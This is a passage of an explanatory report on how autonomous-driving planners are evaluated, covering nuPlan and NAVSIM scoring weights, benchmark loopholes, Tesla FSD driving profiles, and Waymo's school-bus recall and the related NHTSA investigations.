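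*NAVSIM* took these weights from the 2023 nuPlan competition and from the cost weights of PDM-Closed, the simple planner with 15 candidates, and named its metric the PDM Score after that planner. The weights one team chose for its own planner thus became part of the standard for judging other planners.

*NAVSIM* calls the weights robust because giving the three terms equal weight left the top three entries in its 2024 competition in the same order. But that order was unlikely to change. Progress and time to collision already had equal weights, so the test mainly raised the weight of comfort. Every learned planner in the paper's comparison scored 99.8 or 100 on comfort. If the competition entries did too, comfort would contribute nearly the same amount to each entry's score even at the higher weight. Changing the weight of progress relative to time to collision would have been a stronger test.

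The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8, losing points almost entirely on progress. The benchmark measures progress against what PDM-Closed could safely achieve with perfect information about the scene, and by that standard people drive too slowly. Their perfect safety scores partly result from selection. To remove labelling errors, the designers dropped every scene in which the human scored below 80. A driver who left the drivable area scored 0, and one who failed on time to collision could score at most 58, so none of those scenes remained. The filter would have dropped a scene even if the driver had a good reason to leave the drivable area.

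### Planners built to the score

PDM-Closed chooses among its candidates with a scoring function that "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics" (Dauner et al.). A hybrid version won the 2023 competition against 24 other teams. The planner never changes lanes, partly because it often collided while between two lanes when it tried, and nuPlan penalises collisions heavily.

What a benchmark measures can matter more than its weights. nuPlan also has an open-loop score for how closely a plan matches what the human driver did next. PDM-Closed scores 42 on it, and a learned planner called Urban Driver scores 82. When the planners have to drive in reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92 and Urban Driver scores 50.

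Jaeger and colleagues aimed at the metric in a different way with CaRL, their planner trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

r = (share of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

A soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 that applies while the car is, for example, speeding. T is the one-point deduction for a collision or for running a red light. If the factor for speeding were 0.8, a car that drove a tenth of the route too fast would lose 2 of the 100 points. Each stretch of road counts only once, so the car couldn't make up those points by getting further, although it can in nuPlan's weighted average.

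The designers chose this reward so that the best possible drive under it is also the best under the benchmark's metric. That removes conflicts between training and testing, but the planner also inherits the metric's omissions. The approach is limited for comfort because CARLA, their main simulator, has no human reference values for comfortable driving. They set wide bounds that the software could meet, and they warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. For nuPlan, they had to add a bonus for every moment without an infraction, because the simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early and would otherwise have no more reward to earn.

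Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, run PDM-Closed alongside a learned planner. Their software rejects plans that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, then chooses between the remaining plans with a formula modelled on nuPlan's. It weights time to collision, progress and comfort 7:5:2 and has no speed-limit term. These are some of the main results on nuPlan's standard test scenes:

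| Planner | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL (2025) | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow (2025) | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic (April 2026) | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The replayed human drive does badly in reactive traffic, presumably because a replay can't respond when the other vehicles behave differently. The second column therefore doesn't show that planners drive better than people. CaRL scored highest of the purely learned planners in its own paper's comparison and took 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed.

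Gigaflow trained without any nuPlan data and still scored within half a point of the leader, which is evidence that high scores are not just the result of tuning to the benchmark. Careful driving seems to score well whether or not a planner's designers had this formula in mind.

Among the top-scoring planners, though, the score is little help in finding what remains to be fixed. Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes, and Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16. They judged ten unavoidable for any planner, because the scene started in or just before a crash or the recording contained phantom or unstable objects. In two more, the other road user had caused the collision.

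*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of unusual situations built on nuPlan. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on the standard nuPlan test to 42 on interPlan. In ten scenes with a parked car to overtake, it got past only in the easiest, where there was no oncoming traffic. Mosaic scored 54 on interPlan overall but only 27 on those ten scenes. A planner can therefore score above 90 on the standard test and still handle the stopped van badly.

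### Training on NAVSIM's marks

On NAVSIM, teams now train directly on the subscores. The winner of the 2024 competition learned to predict them for a set of sample trajectories. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidate trajectories, predicts the subscores for each and combines them with the official formula to choose one. The 5:5:2 ratio is then used both to choose the car's trajectory and to score it. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDM Score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result.

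Ang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a plan close to the human's path can still hit something, while one far from it may be safe, so copying one recorded drive is a poor way to train a planner. Because a planner trained only to maximise the predicted scores could exploit errors in the predictions, they also limit how far each round of training can move the planner from its previous behaviour.

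*Driving on Registers* (2026) reported a NAVSIM score of 94.6 in January for a planner called DrivoR, trained with extra simulated data. *CLOVER* reported 94.5 in May. In October, *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.8, and 90.9 on the revised NAVSIM v2, where *CLOVER* had scored 90.4. In *NAVSIM*, one planner was trained three times from different random starting points, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the 0.1-point gap between DrivoR and *CLOVER* probably means nothing.

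These planners have almost reached the human score of 94.8, but very different driving can produce the same total. Humans lose their points by being slow. A planner that crashed in about one of every 19 four-second scenes could get the same total if it matched the reference progress in every scene and made no other mistakes.

### When the human broke the rule too

NAVSIM v2 adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights. Running a red light, which was not penalized in the first version, now reduces the score to zero. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the weighted part of the score now has five terms, with weights of 5 each for progress and time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping, comfort and consistency between successive plans.

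The new version also waives some penalties. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes the rule for each mark m as

m after the waiver = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(planner) otherwise

If the human driver in the recording scored zero on a term, the planner gets full marks on that term whatever it does. This waiver is meant to remove false penalties, such as those caused by a badly drawn map. But careful people also sometimes break the written rules, and a benchmark that penalized every breach would mark down sensible driving. The waiver handles these cases without anyone having to list the exceptions.

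The weakness is that a plan's score can depend on what one recorded driver chose to do. Suppose a planner passes the van in the oncoming lane and the benchmark counts this as a complete failure on driving direction. The plan can still earn full marks if the recorded driver also passed, but it scores zero if that driver waited.

The rule also takes no account of how serious either violation was. Driving direction has a half mark, and a planner that copies the human exactly gets these results:

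| Human's mark | Planner's mark | After the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Copying a minor piece of wrong-way driving halves the score, while copying a major one costs nothing.

According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the waiver also covers collisions and red lights. If the human ran a red light, the planner may run it too. A recorded "collision" is more likely to be a labelling error than a real crash, but the waiver then turns off the collision score for the whole scene, so the planner could hit something else without penalty. The drivers were told to drive naturally and safely, so they probably had fewer bad habits than the public. A narrower rule could excuse the planner only for a violation of the same kind, involving the same object and no worse than the human's.

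The waiver doesn't apply in the synthetic scenes that form the second stage of some NAVSIM v2 tests, so a planner can lose points there for behaviour excused in the first stage. Published scores should also be compared with care, because the benchmark's maintainers corrected how their software applied the waiver. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from the older software with an asterisk.

### Scoring by the reasons of those affected

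In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) assigned weights to people instead of to terms such as comfort. They simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with double solid lines and no oncoming traffic, and compared four trajectories: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind.

Each trajectory gets a mark from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid a long wait, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car following close behind for long. The overall score is

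S = B(w) × (w₁·policymaker + w₂·driver + w₃·cyclist)

where the weights add up to 1, and B is a balance factor that shrinks as they become less equal.

With equal weights, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured passing with a large gap, and more on the policymaker favoured staying behind. At some weightings, a small change was enough to switch the manoeuvre, as happened in the van example when the line penalty passed 11.25. Here, though, a reader can see whose interests each change serves.

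The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. However, it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number. If someone's weight is exactly zero, every trajectory scores zero and they tie. If the weight is even 0.001, the factor doesn't change the ranking, and that person still has almost no influence on it.

The shapes of the scoring curves also reflect value judgements. Suryana and colleagues used the same constant, 0.2, in every curve, so each score falls by about 18 per cent per unit. The unit is a metre over the line for the policymaker, a second of following beyond a set limit for the driver, and a metre of missing clearance for the cyclist. They acknowledge that a police officer might see crossing the line as simply legal or illegal, and they leave it to later studies to ask people whether the scores reflect their reasons.

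The method may be most useful in reverse: a regulator could start from the trajectory a planner chose and work out which weights would make it the best of the four. If the planner stayed close to the cyclist, and that trajectory scores best only when the driver's time counts for most of the total, the regulator can tell without seeing the code that the planner appears to give time most of the weight.

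### Asking people to grade the driving

Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark uses human judgement instead of a formula to score each plan. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), trained raters graded three possible trajectories for each rare or difficult situation from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. The best trajectory usually scored well, while many of the third-ranked ones scored below 6. The benchmark grades a planner by comparing its plan with the rated trajectories.

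*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published results on the hidden test as of October, including 7.856 for the planner FROST-Drive and 7.84 for SimWAM. These planners have more room for improvement than the leaders on NAVSIM, though the two scales aren't comparable.

Raters can respond to things that no formula lists, such as a plan that is legal but rude. They still trade one consideration against another, but nobody can tell from the grades how much weight each one received. The raters also view the scene from outside, so a grade may not reflect how close the car felt to a cyclist on the road. The benchmark then reintroduces weights by averaging the scores for eleven categories of situation, which makes a rare category count as much as a common one.

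Ratings seem better suited to checking a formula than to replacing it. In the crowd study of nuTonomy's rulebook, for example, all 14 workers disagreed with the ranking in one case. Benchmark designers could similarly take plans that their formula scores as equal and ask people whether they would accept a rough ride for 16 extra metres.

### Reporting more than one number

Publishing the average score for each term is a start, but *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that these averages don't reproduce NAVSIM's total, because the multiplication happens scene by scene. For example, two planners might each drive two scenes. The first collides and leaves the road in the same scene and drives perfectly in the other, so its total is one half. The second collides in one scene and leaves the road in the other, so its total is zero. Yet both average one half on collisions and one half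 on staying on the road. Other researchers therefore need the scores for every scene to apply different weights.

With those marks, a team can report the weights at which the ranking changes. Suppose two planners pass both multipliers everywhere and tie on time to collision. The first averages 0.95 on progress and 0.80 on comfort, and the second 0.85 and 1. The first scores 0.10 higher on progress and 0.20 lower on comfort, so it wins only if progress has more than twice the weight of comfort. NAVSIM's ratio is 2.5, so the first planner wins there, but the second would win with equal weights. A reader who cares more about comfort could then see which planner to prefer.

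Le Large and colleagues halved or doubled the weights on progress and time to collision inside their planner, Mosaic, and its nuPlan score changed by at most 0.33 points. This suggests that the score is not very sensitive to those weights, though 0.33 points is close to Mosaic's whole lead over Gigaflow in reactive traffic. The result is weaker evidence about how the weights affect driving, because nuPlan graded every version with the same fixed weights, and Mosaic was choosing between only two plans, which tied in more than half of all time steps.

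Mosaic did worse than the better of its two component planners in 4 of 14 scene types, by up to 2.4 points. nuPlan's recordings would also allow a breakdown by city. They include double parking in Boston, Pittsburgh's customary left turns, crowded hotel entrances in Las Vegas and driving on the left in Singapore. If each city had the same number of scenes, a planner that scored 96 in three of them and 84 in the fourth would average 93, and the average alone wouldn't show the lower score.

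NAVSIM's software lets users change the weights and thresholds, so a regulator could grade the same drives by local priorities. But the recordings cover only two countries and leave out night driving and heavy rain, so a regulator elsewhere would need to collect local scenes first.

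## Tesla and Waymo: driving style in commercial fleets

The weights in nuPlan and NAVSIM are public, but Tesla and Waymo don't publish the values in their driving software. Outsiders have to infer the software's trade-offs from owner's manuals, release notes, regulatory filings, and how the cars drive.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the car. The driver can choose between several driving styles. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It owns all of them and controls their software.

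### What the companies reveal about their planners

Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a computer that takes in camera images, runs neural networks and decides how to drive. It does not specify whether a network outputs the trajectory directly or a formula chooses among candidates. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, adds that navigation and routing are now part of the neural network so that the car can deal with blocked roads in real time, so at least one task that older planners handle separately has moved into the network. A style setting could be an extra input to such a network or could adjust a cost function that checks the network's output, and the driver would see no difference.

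Waymo has disclosed a little more, because it had to explain a fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a method for predicting what other road users intend, and separate features that keep its cars from blocking buses. It also describes one aim overriding another, which sounds like a planner with explicit priorities, though engineers might describe a trained network's behaviour in the same words.

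### From a speed offset to Mad Max

Tesla's first driving profiles were called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, they differed in following distance, number of lane changes and behaviour at yellow lights. By choosing Average or Assertive, the driver also allowed the car to roll through stop signs, which is illegal.

By April 2025, a version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* offered three driving profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, with Standard as the default. Drivers could also set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. Version 14, released that October, removed this setting. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds.

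Version 14 also added a profile at each end of the range. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates the slowest, Sloth, to version 14.1 and the fastest, Mad Max, to version 14.1.2. A Tesla owner's post in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* shows that Mad Max had reached customers by 16 October. The manual and release notes describe the five profiles as follows:

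| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | under the speed limit | more conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | that of the slower lanes | very few lane changes |
| Standard | normal, matching the traffic | not described |
| Hurry | faster | more frequent changes |
| Mad Max | faster than Hurry | more frequent changes than Hurry |

Of Tesla's speed profiles, only Sloth has a description that mentions the speed limit. Besides the profile, the car uses posted limits, map data, surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on different streets. If people usually speed on a particular road, the surrounding traffic and past data could lead the car to speed there too.

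The old percentage setting was crude, but a driver who set it to 10 per cent knew that the car might do 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. "Hurry" gives no such figure, and the descriptions don't indicate whether a faster profile also makes the car pass closer to cyclists or turn through shorter gaps in traffic.

By January 2026, Tesla had made new owners start with a slower profile, and the manual now gives Sloth as the default. A cautious default probably helps with drivers who never open the menu. But the car keeps whatever profile a driver picks, so someone who selects Mad Max because they are late will still have it on the next trip unless they change it.

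### Who bears the risk

Suppose a driver's choice of profile raises the speed on a city street from 30 to 35 mph. The people in the car save about 17 seconds per mile. If a pedestrian steps out 19.5 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it would just stop in time from 30 mph, but from 35 mph it would hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph.

The driver and passengers get all of the saved time, but the pedestrian suffers nearly all of the injury. Frequent lane changes similarly benefit the people in the car while making other drivers brake to make room. A driver can weigh the passengers' comfort against their time quite well, but has little reason to think about people outside the car and no information about how much danger the profile adds for them.

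In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency's position that the human at the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle. The driver therefore answers to the police, but only picks a mode from a menu, while Tesla decides how the car drives in that mode. The name may also matter in court. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* reports that the insurance broker Gallagher calls it the language of a "nuclear verdict", an exceptionally large jury award.

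### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, before the release of the Mad Max profile. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

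Because the driver is legally in charge, the agency is focusing on whether the driver has enough warning and time to step in when the car manoeuvres. Some drivers complained that the car gave no sign of what it was about to do.

The most useful document on the question of values is NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency's list of questions to Tesla. For each crash, NHTSA asks what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, and what the system planned to do, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The answers could distinguish between two faults that look identical from the pavement. One is a perception problem, such as mistaking a red light for a green one, in which case the car's weights may be good. The other is recognising the red light and going anyway, which means the system put something else above the law or had no effective rule against breaking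 it.

The summary table that Tesla has to fill in won't show whether the violations cluster in the faster speed profiles, because the letter contains no question about which profile was active. Tesla was also asked for the vehicles' logs, which may contain that information.

Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand on 12 January 2026, according to the extension request published by NHTSA (2026), and the agency moved the deadline for its reply to 23 February. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA upgrades such a case to an engineering analysis when it finds signs of a real and significant safety problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It did this in March 2026 with a separate investigation of how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. An upgrade appears as a new entry in the agency's records. On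 2 December 2026, the ten newest entries, which went back to late October, included none about Tesla.

In a smaller case, a petitioner alleged in September 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and supplied three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The agency opened the file on 9 October, agreeing only to consider whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, Tesla will find it harder to shift responsibility for the speed to a customer.

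### Waymo's cars and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and wait. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus stopped this way. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 such cases since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

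By Waymo's account, its software already had two reasonable aims before the trouble began. Cars should stay stopped for a school bus that is loading, and they should avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what others intend. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on to clear the road.

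Waymo hasn't published a formula for this, but a simple one shows how it could happen. Suppose the planner assigns a cost of 50 to blocking a bus and 20 to passing its stop arm, and q is the estimated probability that the bus is waiting for the car to move. Staying put has an expected cost of 50q, so the car passes when q is above 0.4. If the old software estimated q at 0.2 beside a loading bus and the new software estimates it at 0.5, the car will pass instead of waiting. Neither cost has changed, so an auditor who compared the weights before and after the update would find nothing wrong.

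Waymo attributes the violations to the change in prediction rather than to a bolder driving style. There had also been possible violations before. NHTSA opened an earlier investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and unexpected behaviour, and Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) notes that the agency closed it 14 months later without further action.

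The repaired software now prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out over getting out of the way. In nuTonomy's rulebooks, this would be a change in the order of two rules. Waymo installed the change between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Waymo told Reuters that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

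The agency is still looking for the cause of the later incidents. One possibility is that a rule's ranking takes effect only when the car knows the rule applies. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo says that in the incident that started the investigation, the car approached from an angle where it couldn't see the lights or the sign. Ranking the stopping rule first wouldn't help a car in that position. The car would need to treat any stopped school bus as probably loading until it could see otherwise, and would sometimes wait unnecessarily.

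### Who can change the driving after release

Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the school-bus repair on 30 October 2025. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Every car already had the new software before the public could read the reasons.

The same bodies can limit where the cars go. In 2026, after problems around roadworks, the committee restricted driving on freeways, and Waymo began to lift the restriction on 25 June, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). Nobody needs to know the weights to write such rules. For example, KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district could say exactly what it wanted, but it had to rely on Waymo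 or a regulator to act on the request.

Tesla can change the effect of a driving profile without changing the driver's setting. According to its version 14 release notes, the profile "now has a stronger impact on behavior". A driver who chose Hurry under the old software could therefore get a different balance between speed and caution from the one they had agreed to. The notes do not quantify the change.

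#### Different places

Tesla's profiles also vary by country. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles, from Sloth to Hurry, and no Mad Max. The US manual describes Sloth as driving under the speed limit, while the Mexican edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has it driving "at or below" the limit, which may be only a difference in wording. Tesla acknowledges that the system has to adapt to each country's roads and driving behaviour over time, and tells drivers in new markets to be especially careful. The supervising driver is meant to handle what the software hasn't yet learned.

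Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the company has to get local rules right before it carries passengers. In late 2025 it was planning to expand to London and Tokyo. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should pass a stationary school bus slowly and carefully rather than wait behind it, so a car that kept its Texan priorities in London would hold up traffic for no legal reason. A regional setting can easily switch off the Texan rule, but it is harder to decide what should replace it, because "slowly and carefully" has to be turned into a speed and a distance.

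### Should passengers choose the style?

People differ in how much speed and movement they can tolerate, and they know their own limits better than the manufacturer does. Someone who gets carsick may want fewer lane changes even if the trip takes longer. A driver who finds the car too timid may switch the system off or keep pressing the accelerator. Tesla drivers are also responsible for how the car drives, so it is fair to give them some control over it.

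These are good reasons to let people choose how the ride feels, but they don't justify letting someone save time by putting a pedestrian at greater risk. The argument from responsibility also doesn't apply in a robotaxi, where the passenger isn't driving and may not be able to see what the car is about to do.

A designer could separate the two kinds of setting. Passengers would control how gently the car brakes, how strongly it prefers to stay in its lane, and its speed below a fixed maximum. That maximum, the rules for stopping and the clearance from people outside the car would be the same for everyone. Sloth already comes close to this, since it can only make the car drive below the legal speed limit.

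It is hard to decide where to set the fixed limits. If everyone else on a road drives 10 mph over the speed limit, a car that never exceeds it will hold up impatient drivers, some of whom will overtake. Tesla deals with this by letting Standard follow the traffic, so how much the car speeds depends partly on how much other drivers do. A legal maximum also does not prevent driving that is lawful but too fast for the conditions, such as 30 mph past a crowd of children. To prevent that, the fixed limits must include one on risk to others.

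### What crash figures can and can't show

Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. This is strong evidence about the cars' overall safety, but much weaker evidence about the trade-offs that produced it.

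An automated car can take more risks than a human driver and still crash less often, because it reacts faster and isn't distracted by a phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human driver causes one dangerous encounter per 1,000 miles and one in 500 of these ends in a crash, which gives one crash per 500,000 miles. If an automated car causes twice as many dangerous encounters but only one in 10,000 ends in a crash, it crashes once per 5 million miles. It frightens cyclists twice as often, but its crash rate is 90 per cent lower.

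The school-bus cases did not appear in the crash figures because nobody was hit. Nineteen passes without a collision are weak evidence that passing was safe. If each pass carried the same risk, a regulator could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a collision was below about 15 per cent per pass. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updated cars do better than people around school buses. If he meant the average driver, that comparison is less demanding than Britain's planned standard of a careful and competent driver.

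Crash figures are even less informative about Tesla's profiles. FSD has a human supervisor, so a low crash rate may partly reflect alert drivers correcting the car's mistakes. People who choose Mad Max probably also differ from people who choose Sloth, and may use FSD on different roads. Serious crashes are also rare. If cars had one every 10 million miles in one profile and 20 per cent more in another, researchers would need more than 4 billion miles in each profile to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

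Public records don't help much in comparing driver-assistance settings, because some don't identify which system was on. In September 2026, Lambert reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* on the death of 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but Lambert could identify it in his headline only as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", although Autopilot is a different, simpler system than Full Self-Driving. Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026) had to leave the same question open in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

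Ordinary driving is a better source, because every trip contains choices. Suppose observers film many cars from one fleet behind stopped vans on two streets. On the first street, going round a van means 4 seconds over the centre line, and the cars start to do it when it saves them at least 40 seconds. On the second street it means 8 seconds over the line, and they do it when it saves at least 70. If w is the cost of a second over the line and r the cost of the collision risk, both measured in seconds of delay, then

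4w + r = 40
8w + r = 70

which gives w = 7.5 and r = 10. The observers would have recovered two of the planner's trade-offs without seeing any code.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same on both streets and that the car behaves as if it were minimising a weighted sum. Footage from a third street would test both assumptions. All the footage would also have to come from one software release. Waymo's August 2025 update changed what its cars did behind a stopped bus within weeks, so combining footage from before and after it would have given a single set of weights that described neither version.
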